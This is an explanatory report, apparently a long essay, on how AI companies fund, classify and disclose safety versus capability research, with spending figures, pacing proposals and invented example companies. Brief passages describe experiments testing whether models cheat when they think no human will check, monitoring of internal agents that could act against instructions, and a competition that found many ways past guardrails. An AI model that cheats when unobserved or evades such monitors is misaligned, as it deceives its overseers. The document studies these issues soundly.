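# How AI companies fund safety and reliability research, and how they justify and report the spending

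## What safety and reliability research is and how an AI company pays for it

AI safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, either through misuse or by acting against their developers' intentions. Reliability research is meant to make them do their tasks consistently, with fewer errors, fabrications and failures. The companies that build the most capable models do much of this research themselves, using money, staff and computing power that could otherwise go to building stronger models or serving customers. Most of the available spending figures come from two of these companies, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), because parts of their accounts have become public.

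The harms vary a lot. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists models that can find critical software flaws at large scale, systems that act outside their developers' control, and the automation of AI research, which could make the other dangers worse. In a safety project aimed at loss of control, researchers might give a model a long software task and plant chances to cheat in it. They would vary the clues about whether a human will check the work, count how often the model cheats under each condition, and then look for a training method that reduces the cheating.

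A reliability project is more like ordinary quality control. A team might collect several thousand legal questions with known answers, measure how often the model's answers cite court cases that don't exist, and retrain it to reply "I don't know" when it can't answer correctly.

Capability research is work meant to make models more powerful. The clearest example is training the next model, along with running the many smaller experiments that determine how to train it.

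The three overlap. Getting a model to invent fewer court cases, for example, makes it less likely to hurt someone and also easier to sell, and people disagree about whether such work should count as safety.

### What the money buys

A research budget has three parts: staff, compute, and outside contracts and grants. Compute means computing power, measured in chip-hours or money spent.

Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, gives some idea of how spending divides between staff and computing. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company spent $3.15 billion on personnel and $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. These totals cover the whole company, including salespeople and the computing used to serve customers, so they are only a rough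 guide to a research team's budget.

Contracts and grants pay for work by people outside the company, such as university groups and specialists who try to break a model before release. Some of this work requires more from the company in access than in fees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic staff had to provide the evidence, answer questions and decide what to redact, and none of that work appears as a payment to a contractor. Outside work can also create legal exposure. Franzen notes that some of Anthropic's agreements with outside evaluators leave the company with uncapped liability for certain third-party claims.

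### Why compute is often the scarcest part

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Yet the company has disclosed that it has at times asked cloud providers for more computing capacity than they were willing to supply, Franzen reports.

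Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to Anthropic, but they also own stakes in it, buy its products and compete with it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning in its S-1 that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs." New capacity also takes years to arrive, and some of the deals Forlini describes start only between 2028 and 2031.

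A company that needs chips sooner pays more for them. The clearest example is Anthropic, which made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which costs "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. The hourly price of AI chips had already risen by about 30% in the first months of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

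The rental price also understates what a chip-hour costs a company when customers are waiting. Sacra calculates that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its compute and infrastructure expense. That expense includes research, so revenue per dollar of compute that serves customers must be higher. Suppose half the compute served customers. Each dollar spent on that half would have brought in about $3.44 (1.72 ÷ 0.5), so the company would lose that much in sales for every dollar's worth of chips it moved from customers to a safety team. This figure is an average, and the last chip added probably earns less. It also holds only while demand exceeds supply, as it did for much of 2026. A finance department will make some version of this calculation.

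Anthropic has said that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Many projects will be short of experienced people rather than chips. But Anthropic (2026) also restated, in the research agenda of its in-house institute, its older view that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier systems. Experiments on the largest models need the same kind of chips that the products run on.

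### Three uses for the same chips

Capability research, safety research and serving customers all draw on this supply. Serving customers means running a finished model to answer their requests, which engineers call inference.

Research and training accounted for most of Anthropic's compute expenses in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Drawing on press reports, Epoch AI puts the cost of training models that year at $4.1 billion, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that, by the company's own estimate, safety work used about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026.

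The competition for compute limits how much customers can use. Kim (2026) described heavy users who hit their limits after a few prompts and rearranged their working days around off-peak hours. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even with record investment, the industry was not buying enough compute to meet full demand.

Companies can generally move chips between these uses fairly freely, and some policy ideas depend on this. IFP, a US think tank, proposes that if automated AI research passes a set risk threshold, companies should have incentives to shift compute and talent out of it, either into serving users or into making such research safer. But Epoch AI points out that when a cloud provider runs a developer's models for the provider's own customers, the developer may have no operational control over those chips and so be unable to switch them to research.

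Announcements to investors rarely list the three uses together. When Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion in May, it said the money would "advance our safety and interpretability research" (interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model), expand compute to meet demand, and scale products and partnerships. In that sentence, it did not separately list training stronger models, which had cost it billions the year before.

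### How large the sums are

Anthropic took in $16.286 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, up from $1.163 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Rijo reports third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion, more than in the whole first half. The company also had a first-half net loss of $80.7 billion. About $72.4 billion of that came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments as the company's valuation rose, so that part of the loss did not take money away from research.

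Spending on compute has also grown quickly, though much more slowly than revenue. EconoTimes gives $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that this spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI started from a higher base, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

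| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.4bn | – |
| 2024 | $2.5bn | $6.8bn |
| 2025 | $6.8bn | $16.3bn |
| January–June 2026 | $8.9bn | – |
| July–September 2026 | $9.9bn | – |
| 2026, full year | – | $50bn (planned) |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the 2024 and 2025 figures are cloud bills that Epoch AI collected from press reports, while Anthropic's 2026 figures come from its own accounts and also cover infrastructure. The growth is far too large for these differences to matter much.

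At this pace of growth, a safety budget fixed in dollars becomes a much smaller share of compute spending even if nobody cuts it. For example, a hypothetical safety programme that uses $20 million of compute a year would have equalled almost 5% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2023, but would equal 0.05% at the rate of late 2026.

Anthropic's revenue roughly covers its operating costs, but OpenAI needs outside capital to cover its own. In the third quarter, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026), and an operating loss of more than $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). Its operating costs were therefore more than twice its revenue.

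### One-off projects, continuing programmes and running costs

Safety spending also differs in how long it lasts. One-off research ends once it answers a single question, such as whether a new model could help someone break into a power company's network. In a continuing programme, such as interpretability research, a standing team works on a problem for years. Running safety costs are the ongoing costs of safeguards such as monitoring and filtering. They are not research costs, although the safeguards usually came from research.

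Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) is an example of a running cost that rises with each additional agent. IT之家 reports that in August 2026 one system checked more than a billion agent decisions before they took effect and blocked about 0.002% of them. Another system reviews finished work, flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and sends the 50 or so most serious to human reviewers.

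Continuing programmes are the hardest to protect from cuts. A one-off study has an end date, and its money is often already set aside. Cutting running safeguards has an immediate effect, because agents go unwatched that same day. But no product launch waits for a continuing programme's results, and no customer complains when they are late. A manager can halve the programme's chips this week, promise to restore them next quarter, and see no harm at first. The damage appears later, when a long series of experiments has gaps and the people who understood the work have taken other jobs.

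When demand for AI is high, a safety programme could lose its chips, because chips are scarce and each chip-hour could earn the most from customers. If demand fell, the programme could lose staff instead, because the company would still have to pay for its infrastructure. Franzen reports that usage-based sales made up 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue and that much of its revenue comes without long-term customer commitments, while its infrastructure contracts can require payment for years, even for capacity it does not use. If customers left, Anthropic would still owe those payments and would have to cut other spending, such as salaries, outside contracts and grants. Researchers might then get the idle chips, unless another company wanted to rent them. Elon Musk's xAI found such a customer in Anthropic, which Epoch AI reports agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for one entire xAI data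 centre and part of another. This account of what a safety programme could lose is an inference from how the contracts work, and testing it would require a record of actual cuts.

### Who has to be persuaded

Investors supply capital, and they can withhold it or ask for a lower share price. They matter most when a company's plans cost more than it earns, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) finds that the largest developers are planning infrastructure that costs far more than their current profits. Investors do not always gain control in return for their money. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposes selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise roughly $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. Even together, the buyers could not outvote the co-founders on general matters, because the co-founders'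 special share carries 50.1% of those votes.

Directors can approve a budget, send it back, or replace the executives who drew it up. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. An independent trust generally elects most of Anthropic's board. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule that trust.

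Staff hold some formal power at Anthropic, though their own class of shares votes only on limited matters. They also have everyday power because they can take a job, turn it down or leave, and a safety programme depends on a few people who are hard to replace.

An AI company's revenue comes from customers, who can quickly cut their spending if they pay by usage. About 250 customers each brought Anthropic at least $10 million in revenue over twelve months. A customer that large can ask for evidence of reliability before signing, but it can ask just as firmly for more computing capacity, which uses the same supply of chips as research.

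Governments can buy a company's products, investigate it, or make rules for it. Several US states require AI companies to publish their safety practices. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sent Anthropic a formal demand for information on subjects including product safety and security.

The public has no vote on these budgets but can influence them through the other groups. People can stop using a product, press their representatives for rules, or vote against a data centre in their town. Companies also address the public directly. Anthropic published figures on how it divides its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* because, it said, the public needs more information while the world considers whether to slow AI development.

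## Deciding which spending counts as safety

Anyone who draws up or judges a safety budget first has to decide what belongs in it. Anthropic's 6% estimate, for example, would have been different if the company had counted different spending as safety.

People commonly decide whether spending counts as safety by asking one of three questions: why the company does the work, what the work does to the model, or whether the company would have paid for it anyway. A project that stops a model from inventing court cases might count under the first question but not the third, because law firms wouldn't buy the product otherwise. Purpose is the easiest of the three to claim, and effects may show up only years later, in another team's project. The third question comes closest to what most readers of a safety budget want to know, which is how much the company gave up, but answering it means guessing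 what the company would do if it cared only about sales.

### The hard cases

In training on human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the company trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Companies use this to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, which is a reason to count it as safety. But it also makes models better at following instructions and finishing tasks, which is what customers pay for, and a company's accounts may not separate the two purposes. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a single training stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code as well as to be helpful, honest and harmless. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* likewise puts better reasoning and the refusal of malicious requests in the same phase. A company could reasonably count what it added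 for safety, such as the dangerous test requests, the people who graded the answers and the extra training runs. If it counted the whole stage, its safety budget would include a lot of work on coding.

Whether interpretability research counts as safety depends on the project. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how neural networks work. Over the past year it has moved towards work that it expects to affect safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read the written reasoning may miss problems. The team also investigates why models misbehaved in particular incidents. This newer work has a more direct safety purpose than the older agenda and is less likely to produce general insights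 that could help someone build a stronger model, though finding the cause of an unwanted behaviour also helps to fix a fault in the product.

**Evaluations of dangerous capabilities** test whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists them as a research priority and warns that better ones may be critical within months. As evidence that these systems are hard to test, it cites a competition that found more than 60,000 ways past the guardrails of 19 AI systems in commercial use. The case against counting all of this work as safety spending is that testers have to get the model's best performance out of it, which product teams also want to know how to do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cautioned that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities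 out of a system, rather than just testing it, could be sensitive to share. Running a known test is safety work, but inventing a way to make the model perform better on the test could be both safety and product work.

**Misuse filters** detect or block harmful requests. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude rates each conversation right after responding, reporting whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved and how urgently a human should look. On Claude Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger filter had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Developing the method was research, but using it on every conversation is a running safety cost. A budget that combines the two will grow with customer traffic even if research spending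 stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the method also works better as the model improves. This makes it awkward to count everything that improves safety as safety spending, because training a stronger model would then qualify.

Protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can reasonably count as safety spending because a thief who has them can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes US companies as far from secure against attacks by foreign states. But the weights are also among a company's most valuable trade secrets, and it would guard them even if they were harmless. A fair compromise is to count only protection beyond what the company would buy to keep out competitors, such as defences against a foreign intelligence service.

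Monitoring a company's internal AI agents clearly reduces harm, because it can stop them from damaging the company's systems or acting against its instructions. It is also part of the cost of using agents. Since that cost grows with the number of agents, a company's safety spending can rise simply because it has taken on more risk. Anthropic publishes its measures of how well it oversees agents separately from how it divides its compute, so readers can see whether oversight improved or only became more expensive.

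Work against fabricated answers is mostly reliability research, though some of it is also safety research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) helps separate the two by contrasting mainstream AI work, which improves average performance, with alignment research, which has to limit the worst outcomes, including those that someone deliberately provokes. If a medical assistant gives a wrong dose in 0.1% of its answers, a team that lowers the assistant's overall error rate is doing reliability work, even if the dangerous doses remain. A team that studies those failures and tries to provoke more of them has a much better claim to the safety budget.

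Some policy and legal staff negotiate access for outside evaluators or write the company's published safety practices, while others defend lawsuits and lobby against new rules. A company would have to split them by task to count only the safety work, and it may be tempted to count the whole department. These staff use almost no compute, so the choice matters only when the company reports its safety share as a percentage of staff.

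### Defining capability research instead

Two proposals from November 2026 instead define capability research and then look at what is left. Both come from people who want to slow AI development by limiting the compute that companies use to make models more capable, a policy they call pacing.

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a standard definition that a law or voluntary commitment could use. They set three requirements for it. Cutting the compute used for "capabilities activities" should substantially slow AI progress. This should remain true when companies change or relabel their work to escape the limit. Experts should also largely agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it improves capabilities.

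Westover and Sheffield acknowledge that the simplest definition with all three properties would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a more complicated one because it lets companies use their remaining compute to improve safety and leaves room for outsiders to use the models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. The categories they treat as non-capabilities include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development."

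They would much rather count harmless work as capability than count real capability work as safety. Their second property explains why. If a company gets one capability project classified as safety, it can get others classified the same way until the limit restricts very little. Counting a harmless project as capability uses up some of the company's allowance, but the limit still works. They don't worry much about activities that need little compute, since misclassifying those hardly changes the total.

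Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping the exemption for narrow safety activities if it made the definition too hard to apply. Safety research would then count as a capabilities activity and compete with model training for the same limited compute. The rule would be simpler to enforce, but it would remove some of the room for safety work that the more complicated definition was meant to provide.

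Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, similarly count compute as "capabilities" if it has any positive effect on capability, even if the same work also helps safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to support any of these. Most training on human feedback would count as capabilities, and so would interpretability work that improved the next model.

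Dean and Larsen's wording is looser in one place, where they define non-capabilities R&D as R&D with "minimal" effects on capability. Two careful people could classify work that falls between "any" and "minimal" effects differently. Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is hard to give, but they say the exact wording matters little as long as nobody can use the exempt research compute for large capability gains.

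Dean and Larsen also give misuse filters their own line. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggests a split between AI R&D, safety R&D and serving outside users, which has no obvious place for the filters. In Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, 64% of all compute goes to capabilities R&D, 4% to non-capabilities R&D and 4% to misuse filters. If all the non-capabilities R&D were safety research, the safety share would be 4% of all compute, or 8% with the filters included. Without the filters, safety would be about 6% of R&D compute (4 ÷ 68).

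Neither proposal is designed to measure safety effort. Removing capability research may leave some product development in what remains, and it will also exclude some real safety research. If a company used a strict rule to judge its own safety team, researchers would have a reason to avoid any project with a possible capability benefit, even when it was the best safety project available.

AI Futures Project would try to avoid classifying research as safety or capability work. It expects most research to be a mixture of the two, and it expects regulators to struggle to tell them apart because companies know far more about their own work. So it proposes that companies spend a minimum share of compute on safety research and publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay for all of it but share the benefit with its competitors. However,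 companies might keep their best production code out of the experiments to avoid leaking it, which would make the research less relevant to the models they sell.

### Capability spillover

Capability spillover is the extent to which safety work also makes models more powerful or easier to sell. Spillover makes safety work easier to fund because it can offset some of the cost. If a $10 million project on catching a model's mistakes also saves the training team $4 million, its net cost is $6 million.

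A reported safety share is less informative when safety research also advances capability. AI Futures Project models a rule under which companies devote 70% of their compute to outside users, 25% to safety research and 5% to capability research. It assumes that the safety research advances capability as much as another 5% of compute would, which makes the true capability effort twice what the allocation shows. This spillover rate is a modelling choice, and a company's accounts would not show it.

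Outsiders would gain a lot from knowing whether safety research also advances capability. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a regulator who must divide compute among capability research, safety research and customers before finding out how well safety research works. The model includes 13 possibilities, and in ten of them safety compute does nothing for capability. In his main comparison, a regulator who knows only that one of those ten is true can choose a division that leaves the probability of catastrophe within 0.15 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator could achieve.

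In Gan's model, the gap with spillover reaches 5.9 points when chips freed from capability research can go straight to customers. Moving compute into safety then slows capability less and takes less away from customers, so the regulator could have supported more safety research than it realized. Finding out in advance whether spillover exists closes the whole gap, while finding out whether safety research is unproductive closes none of it. The percentages depend on assumed risks, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, so the comparison is more useful than the exact numbers.

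Both readings can be right about the same project. A manager who wants the safety work to happen should welcome spillover and say so when asking for money. Someone who reads the safety share as a measure of restraint should discount it because of that spillover. Dean and Larsen list misclassifying capability compute among the failures that can happen without explicit deception. For example, if chips are easier to get from the safety allocation, a team has an incentive to describe its work on long coding tasks as robustness research.

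### One company, two safety shares

Fennick, an invented company, has 1,000 staff in research, engineering, security, policy and law. It spends $2 billion a year on compute, excluding compute used to answer customers' requests. Under the narrow rule, Fennick counts only research whose main purpose is to prevent harm as safety spending. Under the broad rule, it counts any activity that makes its systems safer or more reliable, including running costs and support staff.

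| Activity | Staff | Compute ($m a year) | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building stronger models | 560 | 1,500 | no | no |
| Training on human feedback | 100 | 160 | no | yes |
| Work against fabricated answers | 60 | 60 | no | yes |
| Misuse filters | 50 | 100 | no | yes |
| Monitoring of internal agents | 20 | 80 | no | yes |
| Security of model weights | 80 | 4 | no | yes |
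| Policy and legal | 70 | 0 | no | yes |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 20 | 36 | yes | yes |
| Interpretability | 25 | 20 | yes | yes |
| Research on loss of control | 15 | 40 | yes | yes |
| **Counted as safety, narrow rule** | **60 (6%)** | **96 (4.8%)** | | |
| **Counted as safety, broad rule** | **440 (44%)** | **500 (25%)** | | |

Fennick could truthfully announce that 44% of these staff work on safety, while a critic could point out that safety research gets less than 5% of the compute. If the company also spent $2 billion on serving customers, counting that in the total would lower the critic's figure to 2.4%.

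A few decisions account for most of the gap. Human feedback is the largest item that only the broad rule includes. If Fennick could show that a quarter of that compute went to teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests, it could add $40 million to the narrow count, raising it from 4.8% to 6.8%. Security and policy together make up 15% of the staff but use only 0.2% of the compute, so including them changes safety's share of staff substantially and its share of compute very little.

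Suppose Fennick doubles its use of internal agents the next year and its monitoring bill doubles to $160 million, with everything else unchanged. The broad share of compute rises from 25% to about 28%. The narrow share falls from 4.8% to 4.6%, because total compute spending has grown and research spending hasn't. Fennick could call this a record year for safety investment in a press release.

The narrow rule is better for judging how hard a company is working on unsolved problems. The broad rule gives a fuller idea of what it costs to operate safely, provided the company leaves out spending on work it would have done for its customers anyway. But Fennick would do better to publish the rows of the table and let readers apply their own rule.

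### Questions to ask of a published figure

- What is the total? The same $96 million was 4.8% of one total and 2.4% of another.
- Does the figure measure staff, compute or money?
- Which activity is the largest item in the safety count, and would the company have paid for it anyway?
- Are the running costs of filters and monitoring included? If so, how much of any increase came from more customers or more agents?
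- How did the company treat work with two purposes? It may have counted all of it, none of it or an estimated part.
- Has the training team adopted anything that came out of the safety work?
- Who classified the projects, and did they know what the resulting share would be used for?
- What period does the figure cover? One week could include an unusually large experiment, or miss one.
- Has the rule changed since the last figure? If it has, the company should recalculate the old figure under the new rule.

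## What companies are known to spend

The most direct evidence is Anthropic's estimate that safety research used about 6% of its R&D compute (the compute it uses to research and train models) between 13 and 20 July 2026. Outsiders have instead tried to measure safety effort by counting publications and staff. None of these counts is in dollars, and they can give very different impressions of the same company.

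### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic published its estimate on 17 September 2026, a few days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading AI developers to slow down together. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that the company tracks compute because it shows where developers put their effort and how that changes. Anthropic also called compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research, which would matter if companies had to prove to each other that they were slowing down.

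IT之家 reports that Anthropic's safety estimate leaves out work that makes models both safer and more capable, as well as the separate pool of compute that runs its misuse filters. Anthropic calls the estimate conservative because of these exclusions.

How conservative the 6% figure is depends mostly on how much work has both purposes. If such projects took another 5% of R&D compute, a company that counted all of them would report 11%.

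News reports disagree about what a second figure from the same week measures. IT之家 reports that safety took about 12% of the compute used for AI-driven research, meaning research that Anthropic's own models carry out. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research made up about 12% of all R&D compute, which would not be a measure of safety work. In either case, 12% is not safety's share of Anthropic's overall compute. If IT之家 is right, safety teams were relying on AI agents about twice as heavily as the average research team. EconoTimes adds that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents. A company considering that limit would want to know how much they already use, which makes EconoTimes' version plausible but doesn't settle which report is right.

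One week is also a short window, and safety's share of compute can change even when the safety team does the same work. Suppose that in an ordinary week safety research uses 6 units of compute and the rest of R&D uses 94, so the safety share is 6%. That share falls to 4% if a large training run adds 50 units, or rises to 8% if a run ends and frees 25.

Anthropic expects its numbers to change if companies coordinate on slowing down. If it halved its other R&D compute and kept safety compute the same, safety's share of the total would rise from 6% to about 11%.

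Anthropic cautions that the share of compute used for safety research doesn't directly measure its overall safety effort, because this research usually needs less compute than frontier training. That is reasonable, since five people could spend three months working out why a model lied in one incident and use very few chips. But the share could be 6% whether the safety teams had all the chips they wanted or too few. To show which is true, Anthropic would have to publish how much compute those teams asked for and how much they got.

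The 6% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and outside evaluators have not yet reported on it. Anthropic describes its measurements as prototypes and acknowledges that comparing companies would require a common method and independent checks. It plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access similar to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

There is no well-known equivalent for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceX's xAI. Their safety shares are best treated as unknown rather than low. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of the compute it had secured by then was a promise about future spending, so it doesn't show what the company actually spent. In November 2026 Lifland was still proposing regular, audited reports of compute use as a first step for the industry, which suggests they were not yet normal practice.

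Dean and Larsen's example disclosure gives a similar figure, 6%, but this doesn't confirm Anthropic's estimate because their numbers are illustrative and don't come from a company's records.

### Counting publications

Publications are the easiest part of a company's research to see from outside. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 378 titles: 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023.

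Finke gave each title to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated the probabilities that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. A title counted as safety if its safety probability was at least 50%. Finke then fitted a curve for each company to estimate how the chance that a new publication was about safety had changed over time.

Finke's study of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind found that the safety share of Anthropic's output had clearly fallen. OpenAI's was rising, and DeepMind's seemed to be rising slightly, though much of DeepMind's output was about applications and experimental capabilities. According to Finke, many people in AI safety believe that Anthropic devotes the most resources to making AI go well, with OpenAI and DeepMind tied for second and Meta and xAI further back. The results fitted that belief poorly for the three companies studied, and the study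 didn't cover Meta or xAI. Finke concluded that someone who judged Anthropic and OpenAI only by their current output might rank them equally.

Finke describes the study as an accurate measurement of something with a dubious connection to the real question. The biggest problem is that it counts every item the same, whether a short blog post or a paper that took a large team a year. The companies also publish differently. DeepMind's index lists papers, while OpenAI and Anthropic choose what to put on their websites, and OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for a post than Anthropic does.

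The samples are small too. Anthropic's 86 posts average about 17 a year, and OpenAI's average about six. If half of one year's posts were about safety, a 90% confidence interval based on that year alone would run from roughly 30% to 70% for Anthropic and roughly 16% to 84% for OpenAI. Finke's curves have narrower intervals because they combine several years, but the companies' intervals still overlap or nearly overlap.

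Classifying papers by title adds more error, since one called "Measuring dangerous capabilities" could end up in either group. The cut-off also discards information. If the model rated a title 45% safety, 30% capabilities and 25% other, the paper would count as non-safety even though safety was its most likely topic.

The share of Anthropic's posts that are about safety may have fallen because the company published more on other topics, not because it did less safety research. If it published 10 safety posts out of 12 in one year and 10 out of 25 in a later one, the share would drop from 83% to 40% with no change in safety output. Finke raises this possibility, noting that the people behind products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, may have become more vocal.

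Readers raised further objections when Finke posted the study on an online forum. One pointed out that the study had missed Anthropic's separate alignment research website, the only place where many of its safety posts appear. Finke accepted that a second version would have to include it. Another reader noted that DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models, which lowers its safety share but is irrelevant to how it divides its work on those models.

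The same reader argued, more damagingly, that the leading companies rarely publish research that makes their best models stronger. Finke had expected at least the successful results to appear after six months or so. If the reader is right, most of the capability research is missing from the total, and the published safety share will be far too high. The size of the error will also vary by company, depending on how much each one keeps secret.

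The post counts on Anthropic's *Research* page show how large this effect could be. The page lists seven teams:

| Team | Posts |
|---|---|
| Alignment | 50 |
| Frontier Red Team (tests what models can do) | 39 |
| Interpretability | 35 |
| Societal Impacts | 30 |
| Engineering | 30 |
| Economics | 28 |
| Science | 20 |

There are 232 posts in total if none appears under two teams. Alignment and interpretability make up 37% of them. Adding the red team brings the share to 53%, and adding societal impacts brings it to 66%. All three shares are many times larger than 6%, in large part because none of the seven teams is responsible for training the next model.

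Finke suggests that a better study would use preprints (papers that researchers post before formal review) and weight them by the number of authors or some other measure of effort. This would help account for the difference between a blog post and a year's work, and it would allow comparisons with companies that don't keep a clear list of their research. It still wouldn't include unpublished capability research.

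### Counting staff

In March 2026, the columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people at AI companies focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight." A large airliner seats about 250 to 400 people, so this rough estimate implies a few hundred. Olson argued that investment in safety roles looked negligible beside the money going into more powerful systems, and that this should cause alarm because the technology makes errors, is largely untested in real use and has harmed people's mental health.

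A few hundred safety researchers is a small number for an industry of this size, but a headcount is less useful for judging a particular company. Three hundred safety researchers would be 10% of a research staff of 3,000 but only 3% of a staff of 10,000, so comparing companies also requires knowing the size of each one's research staff.

Outsiders who count safety staff also have to guess a lot. Job titles don't show how people divide their time, and an engineer who spends two days a week on misuse filters could count as one safety employee, as none, or as 0.4. The invented company Fennick could say that either 6% or 44% of its staff work on safety, depending on the counting rule. An outside estimate can therefore be wrong by a large factor even if it includes every employee.

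Headcounts are also becoming a worse guide to how much research gets done. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. A safety researcher counts as one person whether they direct fifty AI agents or none. Olson's estimate dates from March, when this change had barely begun, and hiring and resignations could have changed the headcount since then.

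### Why the methods can rank companies differently

Alder and Birch are two invented companies. Alder is large and tests its safety methods by retraining big models. Birch is smaller, and its safety staff work mostly on theory and on experiments with small models.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| R&D compute ($m a year) | 4,000 | 500 |
| Safety compute ($m a year) | 200 (5%) | 15 (3%) |
| Research staff | 2,000 | 400 |
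| Safety staff | 100 (5%) | 60 (15%) |
| Publications a year | 40 | 30 |
| Safety publications a year | 10 (25%) | 21 (70%) |

Alder spends more than Birch on safety compute, both as a share and in dollars, and has more safety researchers. Birch devotes a larger share of its staff and publications to safety. Each company could truthfully claim to lead the other by choosing which figure to report.

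Absolute amounts are the better measure of how much safety research is getting done, and Alder is doing more of it. To judge how much weight a company gives to safety, it is better to look at the shares of its compute and staff that go to safety. These are best read together, because a company can have plenty of safety researchers and give them very few chips.

Publication counts are the weakest of these measures because a company decides what to publish. Alder might keep a safety result private because it describes a way past the guardrails, while Birch might keep its capability research private to protect its products. Both decisions would widen the gap between the companies in the table without changing what either spends. The counts are more useful for tracking one company over time, as long as its publishing habits stay the same.

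All these methods measure effort, which may not produce results. One reader of Finke's study argued that none of the companies was doing safety work that could prevent human extinction, and that the world would be slightly safer if they had no safety teams, because it would be easier to lobby to shut the companies down. This view is extreme, but a larger safety share would not rebut it, because the disagreement is about whether the research works.

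### Turning the compute share into money

A budget-holder usually needs a figure in dollars. A rough one for Anthropic takes a single multiplication:

safety compute spending = total compute spending × R&D share × safety share of R&D compute

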